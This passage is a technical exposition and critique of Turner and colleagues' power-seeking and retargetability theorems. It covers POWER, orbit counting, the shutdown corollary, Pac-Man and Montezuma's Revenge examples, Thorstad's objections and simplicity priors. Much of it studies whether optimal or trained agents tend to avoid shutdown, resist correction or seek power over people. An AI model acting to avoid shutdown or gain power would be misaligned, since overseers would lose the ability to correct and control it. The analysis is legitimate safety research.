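The larger set is therefore strictly better under φR. As with the two doors, each reward function that favours the smaller set has its own partner that favours the larger one, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

For example, let R give 1 to L₁ and L₂ and 0 to the other states. An agent at L₁ can collect 1 at every step, while an agent at R₁ gets nothing. After the swap, the rewards are at R₁ and R₂, so an agent at R₁ can collect 1 at every step and an agent at L₁ gets nothing.

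The second inequality relies on φ being an involution. If φ moved three states in a cycle, applying it twice would produce a third reward function, and the chain of inequalities would fail. The same proof works for distributions of reward functions if we replace the values with their averages over D.

It is harder to show that an *action* tends to be optimal, because an optimal action must do at least as well as every alternative, including those in neither of the two sets. A swap that helps the larger set might also help one of these outside alternatives, so the theorems about optimal actions have extra conditions that keep the swap from affecting them.

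### The theorems

Proposition 6.6 concerns states. Suppose that F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), the non-dominated options at s′. Then at every discount rate from 0 to 1,

POWER(s, γ) ≥_most POWER(s′, γ).

If s also has a non-dominated option that is not part of the copy, the reverse statement is false at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the eight-state environment, R₁ therefore tends to have at least as much POWER as L₁, and each tends to have at least as much as Off.

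Proposition 6.9 concerns the choice between two actions *a* and *a′* at a state s. Its main condition is that the options after *a* contain a copy of the options after *a′*. There are two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- If the agent can't return to s after taking *a′*, then for most of every orbit, *a* leads to at least as much POWER on average as *a′*.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond *a* and *a′* only by taking one of these two actions at s (or an equivalent action), then for most of every orbit, *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *a′*.

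Going right and going left meet all these conditions, since the agent can't return to the start and has no other way into either side. Going right also gives the agent an extra option, which is to walk straight to R₂ and stay there. So the reverse statements fail at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

Turner and colleagues suggest applying this result to a robot that moves through a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so optimal policies would tend not to break it immediately. The result covers only the choice at hand, and the robot might still break the vase later.

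The remaining two results are for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. This average doesn't depend on what happens before the agent settles into its final pattern of behaviour, only on the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a *recurrent state distribution*. From the start of the eight-state environment, the agent can reach six of these distributions. It can end up spending all its time in Off, L₁, R₁ or R₂, or half its time in each of two neighbouring states on the left or on the right.

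Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns, D₁ and D₂. If D₁ contains a copy of D₂, and the patterns in the two sets share no states with the non-dominated patterns outside both sets, then for most of every orbit, a pattern from D₁ is at least as likely to be optimal as one from D₂. If D₁ also has a non-dominated pattern outside the copy, the reverse statement is false.

We can check this by calculation when the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best average reward lies on the right with probability 0.47, on the left with probability 0.29, and at Off with probability 0.24.

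Corollary 6.14 bears most directly on shutdown. Let x and y be different states that the agent can be sure of reaching and can then stay in forever. Then for most of every orbit, some long-run pattern other than staying in x is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in x. If there is a third such state, the reverse statement is false. The reason is the same swap as before. If staying in x is strictly best under R, then exchanging the rewards of x and y makes staying in y better than staying in x.

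### Pac-Man and shutdown

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the full game of Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement but consider all reward functions on the game's states instead of the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that includes the final position of everything in the maze. In their example, a ghost is immediately to the player's left, so going left leads to one such state, while the other directions can lead to thousands of long-run patterns. By the corollary, agents that maximize average reward tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions are very different from the game's score.

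Turner and Tadepalli describe the agent as avoiding immediate death to reach a terminal state later, so the result does not mean that the agent tries to survive forever. Many of the alternatives to dying now are other ways for the game to end.

The argument about shutdown has the same form. Designers often model shutdown as a terminal state in an agent's task. If the agent has other places where it could stay forever, the corollary implies that it tends not to end up in the shutdown state. Since the agent can never leave that state, this means it tends never to enter it.

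The last step depends on shutdown being irreversible. The corollary also applies to a spot in the middle of a room, because a robot could stand there forever, but the robot can also walk through the spot and carry on. The corollary therefore implies only that the robot tends not to stay there forever, and gives no reason to expect it to avoid the spot.

### Limits within the mathematics

"Most" can mean exactly half. The reward functions that give 1 to a single state of the eight-state environment and 0 to the rest form an orbit of eight. Three of them put the reward on the left and make going left optimal, and three do the same for the right. If the reward is at the start, all actions tie, and if it is at Off, neither left nor right is optimal. Left and right are therefore each favoured by three reward functions, although the right side has strictly more options. Turner and colleagues prove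 that a reverse statement is false, but this shows only that some orbits favour the larger set by a strict majority.

The comparisons are also pairwise, and the majorities for two claims may overlap little. In the Pac-Man table, the cherry has more utility than death in three of the six rows, and the apple has more utility than the cherry in three, but only one row satisfies both. Turner and colleagues make the same point about POWER. The distributions that give Off less POWER than L₁ may differ from those that give L₁ less POWER than R₁, so the theorem does not establish that the whole ranking holds for most distributions.

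A similar caution applies to an agent that makes successive decisions. The forum post *From single choice to successive choices* describes the theorems as results about a single choice. Even if most reward functions in an orbit favour keeping options open at one decision, and most favour it at the next, those that favour it both times could still be a minority.

Exact symmetry is hard to find when γ is below 1, because the timing of every visit matters. In the eight-state environment, the agent reaches Off in one step but has to cross a corridor to reach L₁. No relabelling can turn "be in Off from the first step on" into "spend a step in the corridor, then stay in L₁", so Proposition 6.9 does not establish whether going left tends to be optimal over switching off.

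In fact, there are orbits where switching off wins. Take the reward functions that give −1 to one state and 0 to the other seven, with γ strictly between 0 and 1:

| Where the −1 is | Is switching off optimal? | Is going left optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | no | yes |
| Left corridor | yes | no |
| L₁ | yes | no |
| Any of the other five states | yes | yes |

An agent that goes left must pass through the corridor and can't avoid L₁, since it has to return there from L₂. Switching off is therefore better than going left under two of the permuted reward functions and worse under one. This orbit is a counterexample to Thorstad's summary of the theorem, which is that left tends to be at least as likely to be optimal as shutdown at every discount rate. If the agent maximizes average reward instead, one step in the corridor no longer matters, and each option is better under one reward function.

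Random events make exact copies harder to find even for average reward. If one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random, the agent may be unable to guarantee any particular final position of the maze except the one it gets by dying at once. The corollary would then no longer apply, because it requires a second state that the agent can be sure of reaching. Most reward functions might still favour staying alive, but the theorem wouldn't prove it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy, and they leave the study of "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

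Seeking POWER can also differ from acting optimally. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where the agent can go north or north-east. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

A fork between two paths shows how this can happen. Let X, Y and Z be three places where the agent can stay forever, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], and suppose all other states give zero reward. The north-east path leads quickly to X and Y but never to Z. The north path leads to Z, and also to X and Y by a longer route. For an agent with γ very close to 1, going north keeps three places available, and the largest of three uniform draws is 3/4 on average. Going north-east keeps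 only two, for an average of 2/3. But the best place is X or Y with probability 2/3, and the agent then reaches it sooner by going north-east.

POWER is high after going north because it averages how much the agent can get, including the large gain when Z is much better than the other two. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best choice. The two measures agree when a fork leads to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. In that case, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal for average reward and to bring more POWER. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

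POWER measures what an agent could do if it always knew the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that anyone who buys a lottery ticket has some policy that picks the winning numbers, though it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win. They describe an environment where one state leads to two outcomes that almost any agent can find, while another leads to three outcomes, two of which each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). The second state tends to have more POWER by the original definition, but a learning agent could do more from the first. They therefore define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent actually knows. How far the orbit argument extends to suboptimal agents is a separate question.

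### From POWER to power over people

Readers may take the name POWER to mean more than its definition supports. Thorstad calls one of his objections to the argument *premise shifting*. He takes the strong version of instrumental convergence to be the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that the theorems support a different premise, about whether agents would resist being shut down. That premise helps to answer someone who says that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take control, but it does not show that the system would try to take control.

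Thorstad considers two ways to bridge the gap. One is to argue that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible, both to widen the agent's own choices and to stop humans from narrowing them. He replies that disempowering people might also close off options, since, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow notes, it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. And even an agent that values its options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake.

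The other way is to appeal to POWER directly and argue that if agents tend to seek POWER, they tend to seek power. But having more POWER only means that an agent is better placed, on average, to achieve its goals, and what it would do from there depends on those goals. Thorstad observes that the theorems are equally compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best possible position to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

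The definition supports him, because it contains a single agent, and any people in the environment appear only as part of the rules that determine which state comes next. An agent can gain POWER by learning where a door is, without anyone else losing anything. To conclude that people lose when an agent gains POWER, we would need a model in which they compete for something.

The objection is weaker against the result about shutdown. If a designer wants to switch a system off and the system's optimal policy is to prevent this, the designer has lost some control, whatever the system's goal is. The corollary directly establishes such a tendency for every orbit that meets its conditions. But this is still far from the disempowerment of humanity, and the corollary does not predict what an agent would do to other people to avoid being switched off.

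Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They acknowledge that they have no formal account yet of whether an agent that seeks POWER usually leaves others with less, or under what conditions, and that their theorems don't establish that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner drew bolder conclusions the following year in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022). In the abstract, he takes the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most agent goals conflict with ours. In the introduction, he predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Both claims rest on further assumptions about how an AI system's interests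 would conflict with ours, because the theorems do not include a second agent whose goals could conflict with the first one's.

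## Extending the argument from optimal agents to other decision procedures

The theorems about optimal policies assume an agent that always finds the best policy for its reward function, which no real system does. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument works without this assumption. In the Pac-Man example, death has the lowest utility in two of the six permutations, so an agent that *minimizes* utility dies in two cases and survives in four, the same counts as for the maximizer. Permuting the utilities redirects both agents' choices. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* if permuting its input can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

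### The definition and the theorem

Let θ be the input that directs a decision procedure, such as a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli call θ a *parameter* and write Θ for the set of parameters under consideration. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. In the Pac-Man example, the set A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. A parameter *favours* B if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ), and favours A if the inequality is reversed.

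A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

For the maximizer, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns each parameter that favours A into one that favours B. A permutation never sends two different parameters to the same one, so each orbit has at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

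Several permutations together can give a larger majority. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* if for each orbit we can choose n permutations φ₁, …, φ_n that meet three conditions. They must hold for all parameters θ and θ′ in the orbit that favour A:

- *Retargeting:* every φ_iθ favours B.
- *Closure:* every φ_iθ belongs to Θ.
- *Distinctness:* φ_iθ and φ_jθ′ are different parameters whenever i and j are different.

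Theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable, every orbit has at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A. (If Θ leaves out some permuted versions of a parameter, the theorem counts only those that Θ contains.)

To prove it, suppose that k parameters in an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k different parameters, because a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. By retargeting and closure, all k belong to Θ and favour B. The same holds for each of the other permutations. By distinctness, the n resulting sets don't overlap, so at least nk parameters favour B.

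The maximizer in the Pac-Man example is the case n = 2, where one permutation swaps death with the cherry and the other swaps death with the apple.

Distinctness is easy to overlook. A procedure could choose death when the utilities of death, cherry and apple are (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) or (5, 0, 10), and survival for the other three arrangements. Both swaps turn every death arrangement into a survival arrangement, so retargeting holds for each. But both produce the *same* three survival arrangements, so the procedure chooses death in three arrangements and survival in three.

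The proof doesn't mention rewards, learning or rationality. All the difficulty lies in showing that a particular procedure meets the conditions.

### Random, arbitrary and stubborn choosers

Turner and Tadepalli test the definition on some very simple procedures. One ignores its parameter and picks death, the cherry or the apple with equal probability. It survives with probability 2/3, so no parameter favours death and the conditions hold trivially for any n, even though the agent dies a third of the time. The theorem is about how many parameters favour each outcome, so a large n does not guarantee that the agent will probably survive.

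This procedure picks at random among outcomes, not among button presses. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A player who presses random buttons may well run into a ghost long before reaching any fruit.

Another procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and makes the player die if the number is 1 and survive otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves the player, so this procedure is 5-fold retargetable, although there are only two ways to survive. If we change the rule so that only 6 leads to survival, five of the six parameters lead to death in the same game. Whether most parameters lead to survival therefore depends on how the procedure turns parameters into choices, as well as on how many ways there are to survive or die.

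The theorem fails for a stubborn procedure that always chooses death. No permutation of its parameter makes any difference.

### A learner that tries five actions

A more realistic case comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects treasure. At the start, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that each action has a fixed reward and that an agent has 100 trials to learn which is best. The agent uses the *ε-greedy* method. On most trials it takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it tries one of the other four at random. After the last trial, it settles on the action with the highest estimate.

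Turner and Tadepalli compare going down with the other four actions. Since the rewards are fixed, the agent needs to try the best action only once to learn its value. It does so with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 0.92 for ε = 0.1. If going down is best, the agent will probably settle on it. If we swap its reward with another action's, the agent will probably settle on that action instead. Each of the four swaps leads to a different action, so the agent is 4-fold retargetable.

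The argument needs enough exploration, since for ε = 0.01 the same formula guarantees a probability of only 0.22. Turner and Tadepalli also allow the agent to start with any estimates, which is a problem when two actions tie for best. An agent that starts with a high estimate for going down, and very low estimates for everything else, will favor going down whenever it is one of the two tied actions. That happens in four of the ten ways to place two equal top rewards among five actions, and a 4-fold majority would allow at most two of the ten.

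Both problems disappear if the agent starts with equal estimates and breaks ties at random. Its learning is then equivariant, so relabelling the actions and their rewards together only relabels what it does. If it goes down with probability above 1/2 under some reward function, it jumps with that probability after we swap the rewards of those two actions. The same holds for the other three swaps. No two of the four swaps can produce the same reward function, since the agent would then have to choose two different actions with probability above 1/2 each, which is impossible.

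### Procedures that depend only on expected utility

The same reasoning covers a large class of procedures at once. Some of them interest safety researchers because they don't push as hard towards the best outcome as a maximizer does:

- A *satisficer* picks at random among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is.
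- A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution over options and draws from the top fraction q of it, ranked by expected utility. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing.

The table gives the probability of death for each agent in the Pac-Man example. Each row stands for two of the six permutations. The satisficer's threshold is 3, the temperature is 1, and the quantilizer draws from the top half of a uniform base distribution.

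| Utility of death | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer | Boltzmann | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 |

In every column except the satisficer's, survival is more probable than death in four of the six permutations and less probable in two. For the satisficer, survival is more probable in two and equally probable in four. Turner and Tadepalli write that survival is more probable in two-thirds of the orbit for the satisficer too, but their own figures show a third. The theorem still holds, because death is never more probable than survival for the satisficer.

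All five agents respond only to how much expected utility each option has, and not to which option has it. If we permute the outcomes and their utilities together, the probabilities stay attached to the relabelled options:

f(φX | φu) = f(X | u).

Suppose that a swap φ turns A into part of B and leaves the full set of available options unchanged. If the utility function u favours A, then

f(B | φu) ≥ f(φA | φu) = f(A | u) > f(B | u) ≥ f(φA | u) = f(A | φu).

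So φu favours B. The chain has the same form as the one for optimal policies, with probabilities of choice in place of values.

Now suppose that B contains n copies of A, and that the i-th swap exchanges A with copy i and leaves the other copies alone. If u favours A, then after the i-th swap the agent is more likely to pick from copy i than from any other copy. Two different swaps, i and j, therefore can't lead to the same utility function, because the agent would have to be both more likely and less likely to pick from copy i than from copy j.

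The proof for the quantilizer requires a uniform base distribution, but a designer might choose one that already favors safe behavior. If the base distribution gives death a probability of 0.98 and each fruit 0.01, a quantilizer that draws from the top half dies with probability at least 0.96 under all six permutations. This is a bad design for a game, but it may be what the designer wants if "death" stands for accepting shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to base distributions in which every option in B is at least as probable as every option in A, a condition this distribution is far from meeting.

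The n-fold version also strengthens the earlier result about shutdown. In the eight-state environment, an agent that maximizes average reward can stay forever in Off, L₁, R₁ or R₂. Staying in any of the last three is a copy of staying in Off, so for at least three-quarters of every orbit, some long-run pattern other than staying in Off is optimal, whereas the 2021 theorem guaranteed only half.

### Montezuma's Revenge as a whole game

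Predicting the first action of a game is less interesting than predicting where the agent ends up, and the two predictions can conflict. Suppose the player dies unless it goes down at once. If the parameter assigns rewards to first actions, the count is four to one against going down. If it assigns rewards to later situations in the game, most reward functions favour going down, since a dead player can reach almost nothing else in the game. We therefore have to know which kind of reward the agent acts on before we can use either count.

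Turner and Tadepalli examine whether an agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. In their first analysis, the parameter assigns a separate reward to every screen the game can show, and the agent maximizes the reward of the screen at step 1,000. Some screens can appear only if the agent has left the first room. These screens vastly outnumber the rest because they cover many more rooms, point totals and combinations of items. If there were 50 of these screens for every other screen, the agent would be 50-fold retargetable. In general, the agent is n-fold retargetable, where n is the number of these screens divided by the number of other screens, rounded down.

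An agent could also leave, come back, and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving. Turner and Tadepalli count finishing on such a screen as staying. This can only understate how often the agent leaves, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion.

Most of these reward functions would look like random noise to a person. Designers usually build rewards from a few features, and in the second analysis the parameter consists of four numbers, the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet. The reward is the total value of the items the agent holds at the end. If the agent stays in the first room, it can end up with one key or nothing. If it leaves, it can also end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with another item's exchanges "only a key" with one of these three inventories, so n is 3. For the same game and question, the guaranteed majority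 has shrunk from an enormous ratio to three to one.

Turner and Tadepalli state this result for all possible item values, but their proof ends up covering only positive ones. When all values are positive, the counting argument is hardly needed for an agent that can collect whatever it likes, because a key and a sword together are worth more than a key alone, and the agent has to leave to get the sword. The count matters more when some values are negative. Suppose that one kind of item is worth 1 and each of the others −1. The agent must leave if the valuable item is the sword, the torch or the amulet, and has a reason to stay only if it is the key, which is one arrangement out of four.

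### DQN and Go-Explore

These results apply to an agent that always reaches the best final screen or inventory, which in general would require exhaustive search. In practice, researchers trained agents on the game with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The outcome depended on how well the algorithm explored.

DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari games, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. A reward based on items is zero until the agent picks one up, so DQN would have had the same experience in training whatever the items were worth. No choice of item values could have retargeted it, and it would have stayed in the first room under every permutation of the four values, like the stubborn chooser.

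Go-Explore, a later algorithm, did solve the game. It was much better at finding new places and returning to them. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect that changing the item values would change where the algorithm ended up, but they present this as plausible and don't prove it.

They also describe a hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room, they reason, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would send it out to get the sword. This argument assumes that all four values are positive and different.

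Equal values cause a problem because permuting them changes nothing. If all items are worth zero, the orbit has a single member, and the agent's behaviour depends on the *inductive bias* of the training method, its tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Turner and Tadepalli expect this bias to keep the agent in the first room. An orbit-level tendency has to hold in every orbit, so this one orbit would refute it. They therefore exclude such parameters from Θ.

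### Does more capable training mean more retargetable training?

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that impressive algorithms are often impressive *because* they are retargetable. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 in the starting state of Montezuma's Revenge and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If we swap that reward with the reward for finishing the game, only a strong enough algorithm will learn to win, so only that algorithm is retargetable between these outcomes. Developers also want training methods that work for many tasks, which favors retargetable algorithms too.

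From this they predict that capable enough reinforcement learning will produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function. They label part of the reasoning as speculation, including the assumption that different rewards would give a trained agent different internal goals. None of this follows from Theorem 3.6, which applies only after someone has shown that a training method is retargetable. They have proved this for the procedures based on expected utility and for the five-action learner, but not for any large neural network. They also conjecture that a procedure which gradually approaches a retargetable one will show the same tendency after a finite number of steps.

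The link between capability and retargetability is convincing when poor exploration is what limits retargeting, as it was for DQN, but weaker when the obstacle is something else. For example, developers may start from a network that has strong habits from earlier training, and those habits might persist more reliably in a more capable network when the reward changes. The network could then be capable of far more than its developers can easily redirect it to do.

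### Which parameters are allowed

Whether the theorem applies depends mainly on closure, the condition that the permuted parameters are also allowed inputs. If Θ contains every possible utility function, closure holds automatically, but "most parameters" then includes many that nobody would use. If Θ contains only the utility functions that designers might use, closure can fail.

Suppose that Pac-Man's designers allow only utility functions that rank death highest. Two of the six permutations remain, and the maximizer dies under both. Swapping death with a fruit would save the player, but the resulting utility function is outside Θ. If the designers instead forbid any utility function that ranks death highest, four permutations remain and the player survives under all of them. In both cases the restriction determines the result, regardless of how many outcomes A and B contain.

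In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises an objection he calls *designer neutrality*. He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. In his view, the fact that any good reward function has many bad permutations shows only that designers should use some judgement. They might find the right reward function hard to choose, but he says this needs a separate argument. Thorstad later suggested that his objections to the 2021 theorems should also apply to the work that extends them. This one does, because dropping the assumption of optimality gives us no information about which parameters designers will pick. The theorem itself still holds, and the objection is weaker where designers can't foresee what their choice of reward will lead to.

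For a modern training run, it isn't obvious what the parameter is. One candidate is the reward. When developers train a language model, the reward often comes from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. In principle, we can swap the rewards of any two answers, but a learned reward network tends to give similar scores to similar texts, so it would never produce most of the reward functions that arbitrary swaps create. Swapping features makes more sense, as when developers reward short answers instead of long ones. They could also reward resisting shutdown instead of accepting it, but developers who wanted to stay in control would not do this deliberately.

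The permutations could also act on the training data. If a network starts with no preference between the words "left" and "right", exchanging them throughout its training text should exchange them in what it learns. Shuffling which answer goes with which question is also a permutation, but it mostly produces nonsense that nobody would train on. A network that has already learned from other text resembles the five-action learner with unequal starting estimates, because exchanging two words in the new data need not exchange them in its behaviour.

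Users redirect finished systems mainly through written instructions. "Book a train to Paris" and "Book a train to Rome" differ by a swap of destinations, and a competent agent can follow either. Retargeting and closure are both plausible within a family of instructions like this. But scrambling the words of an instruction usually gives gibberish. Developers also deliberately make models less retargetable by training them to refuse some requests, so a swap that turns a harmless instruction into a harmful one may fail to redirect the agent.

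To say anything about shutdown, we would need a family of instructions that each specify a final situation for the agent to bring about. Being switched off is only one of these situations, so most of the instructions require the agent to keep running until it has finished, which is also what the people giving them want. A conflict arises only if someone tries to stop the agent halfway. Its response then depends on how it weighs the order to stop against its original task, and we can't determine that by counting the possible tasks.

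## From a count of permutations to a probability

Turner and Tadepalli count parameters, but a forecaster wants to know how likely an agent is to resist shutdown. Converting the count to a probability requires a prior over the parameters, and the result depends on how evenly that prior is distributed within each orbit.

### Equal weights

A permutation-invariant prior gives every member of an orbit the same probability. If the set of allowed parameters includes all permuted versions of its members, the following two statements are equivalent:

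- Every orbit has at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A.
- Under every permutation-invariant prior, a parameter is at least n times as likely to favour B as to favour A.

We can turn orbits into a prior over parameters by first drawing an orbit, then picking one of its members uniformly at random. Suppose the orbit has m members, of which b favour B and a favour A. The chance of picking one that favours B is b/m, which is at least n times a/m, the chance of picking one that favours A, because b ≥ na. This holds for every orbit, so it still holds when we average over orbits.

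The inequality for priors implies that b ≥ na for every orbit, because a prior that spreads all its probability evenly over the members of a single orbit is permutation-invariant and so must satisfy the inequality.

The equivalence means that survival in the Pac-Man example is at least twice as likely as death to be the best outcome, provided that relabelling the outcomes makes no difference to the forecaster's probabilities. The utilities can follow a bell curve, a uniform distribution or anything else, and they can be correlated. But the forecaster has to accept that the agent is as likely to rank death highest as to rank the cherry highest.

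The ratio also leaves out ties. For example, a prior that puts all its weight on the all-zero utility function is permutation-invariant, but under it neither death nor survival is strictly better.

### Unequal weights

Now suppose that the prior is not invariant, but that no member of an orbit is more than K times as probable as any other. Let w be the lowest probability in the orbit. The b parameters that favour B have a total probability of at least bw, and the a parameters that favour A have at most aKw. Therefore

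P(favours B) / P(favours A) ≥ bw / (aKw) ≥ n/K.

For n = 2 and K = 10, the guaranteed ratio falls from 2 to 0.2, so, ties aside, B is guaranteed only a sixth of the probability. The Pac-Man example shows that this bound can't be improved. If each of the two utility functions that rank death highest is ten times as probable as each of the other four, the odds are 20 to 4 in favour of death.

In the two-door example, the designers succeed nine times in ten in giving box A the largest number. The two goals that favour the left door have probability 0.45 each, and the four that favour the right door have 0.025 each if they are equally likely. K is therefore 18, and n/K is 1/9, which equals the odds that the agent goes right. The bound guarantees that B is at least as likely as A only when n is at least K.

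We can often do better by comparing only the parameters that the proof pairs up. Each parameter θ that favours A has n partners φ₁θ, …, φ_nθ that favour B. If the i-th partner is always at least 1/K_i times as probable as θ, then

P(favours B) ≥ (1/K₁ + … + 1/K_n) · P(favours A).

With K₁ = 2 and K₂ = 1,000, this gives a ratio of 0.501, so one plausible swap is enough to keep the probability substantial. Using K = 1,000 for both would give 0.002.

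### Simplicity priors

Many people think that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones. A common way to make this precise comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives less probability to hypotheses that take longer programs to describe. For a reward function R, the prior probability is proportional to 2^(−C(R)), where C(R) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes R. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning no program is the beginning of another.

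One might hope that under such a prior only contrived goals would lead an agent to resist shutdown. A permutation argument shows that this can't be entirely right. Let R be a reward function that favours shutdown, and let φ be a permutation that turns every such function into one that favours staying on. We can compute φR with a program that contains a description of φ, a description of R, and c bits of instructions for combining them. So

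C(φR) ≤ C(R) + C(φ) + c.

The permuted goal is therefore at least 2^(−(C(φ) + c)) times as probable as the original. If describing φ and combining the parts takes 10 bits in total, goals that favour staying on have at least 1/1,024 of the probability of goals that favour shutdown.

In a large environment this floor is very low. Specifying which two of a million states to swap takes about 40 bits, which lowers the floor to about one in a trillion. A program could instead search for a suitable permutation, but it would then need a description of the environment, which also adds to the bit count.

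Adding up the contributions of many permutations looks like a way to raise the floor. If the n permuted sets don't overlap, the combined bound is

P(favours staying on) ≥ 2^(−c) · [2^(−C(φ₁)) + … + 2^(−C(φ_n))] · P(favours shutdown).

But the *Kraft inequality*, a basic result about self-delimiting codes, implies that the sum in brackets never exceeds 1. When there are more permutations, each one takes longer to specify. For example, 1,024 permutations that take 10 bits each to specify contribute 1,024 × 2^(−10) = 1. With c = 5, the lower bound is then 1/32, and even a billion permutations would not raise it. Since c is a length and can't be negative, the bound can never show that goals that favour staying on are the majority.

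This limit applies to the bound, and the true probability may be much higher. The bound relies on describing every goal that favours staying on as a rearranged version of a goal that favours shutdown, but many goals that favour staying on have short descriptions of their own. For example, an environment might have 1,025 possible final states, one of which is Off, and each reward function might give 1 to a single final state and 0 to the rest. The table shows how the odds depend on the lengths of the states' names if the rest of the program is the same for every state.

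| Length of the name "Off" | Length of each other name | Odds of staying on to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 11 bits | 11 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1 bit | 11 bits | 1 to 1 |
| 1 bit | 15 bits | 1 to 16 |

All three rows concern the same orbit, so a simplicity prior doesn't settle the question until someone chooses a language for describing goals. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists this dependence on the choice of machine as a well-known problem with the framework, along with the prior's uncomputability. One response to the dependence is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but this does little to help a forecaster who has no data yet about the agent's goal.

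The floor also applies in the other direction. If a goal ranks the cherry highest, swapping the cherry with death gives a goal that ranks death highest and is only slightly more complicated, so simplicity alone can't rule out either kind of goal.

### Majorities that run in a circle

So far we have compared only two sets of outcomes. With three or more, the relation "most parameters favour" can run in a circle. Suppose that a procedure has three parameters that form a single orbit, and that it scores three options as follows:

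| Option | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X beats Y under parameters 2 and 3, Y beats Z under 1 and 3, and Z beats X under 1 and 2. Each majority is two to one, so each comparison is a 2-fold tendency, but no ranking of the three options agrees with all of them. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with parameters in place of voters. If we divide the scores by 6, each column becomes choice probabilities, and the procedure picks each option a third of the time when the parameters are equally likely.

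The circle is possible because a count ignores margins, and for the same reason a majority can be misleading even with two options. Suppose a procedure picks B with probability 0.51 under four of the six permutations in an orbit, and A with probability 0.99 under the other two. B has a two-to-one majority, but if the permutations are equally likely, the procedure picks A about 66% of the time.

Adding up the scores over the orbit solves both problems. We can say that B does at least as well as A when, in every orbit,

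Σ f(B | θ′) ≥ Σ f(A | θ′),

where the sums run over all members θ′ of the orbit. These comparisons can't run in a circle, because in any one orbit they only compare numbers. In the table, all three rows add up to 6, so the options tie. By the same two-step drawing as before, the condition holds exactly when the average of f(B | θ) is at least the average of f(A | θ) under every permutation-invariant prior. If f is a probability of choice, these averages are the chances that the agent picks B and A, which is what the forecaster wanted to know.

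To guarantee such a result, a swap has to reverse the preference without shrinking the margin. If A leads by 0.3 before the swap, B must lead by at least 0.3 afterwards. The swaps that work for procedures based on expected utility meet this condition.

For the five agents in the Pac-Man example, from the maximizer to the quantilizer, the sum gives a probability of death of exactly 1/3 under any permutation-invariant prior. Shuffling the utilities only shuffles an agent's choice probabilities, so each of the three outcomes is equally likely on average. The random chooser dies just as often. The prediction depends only on the symmetry of the prior and the number of outcomes, so it is the same however competent the agent is.

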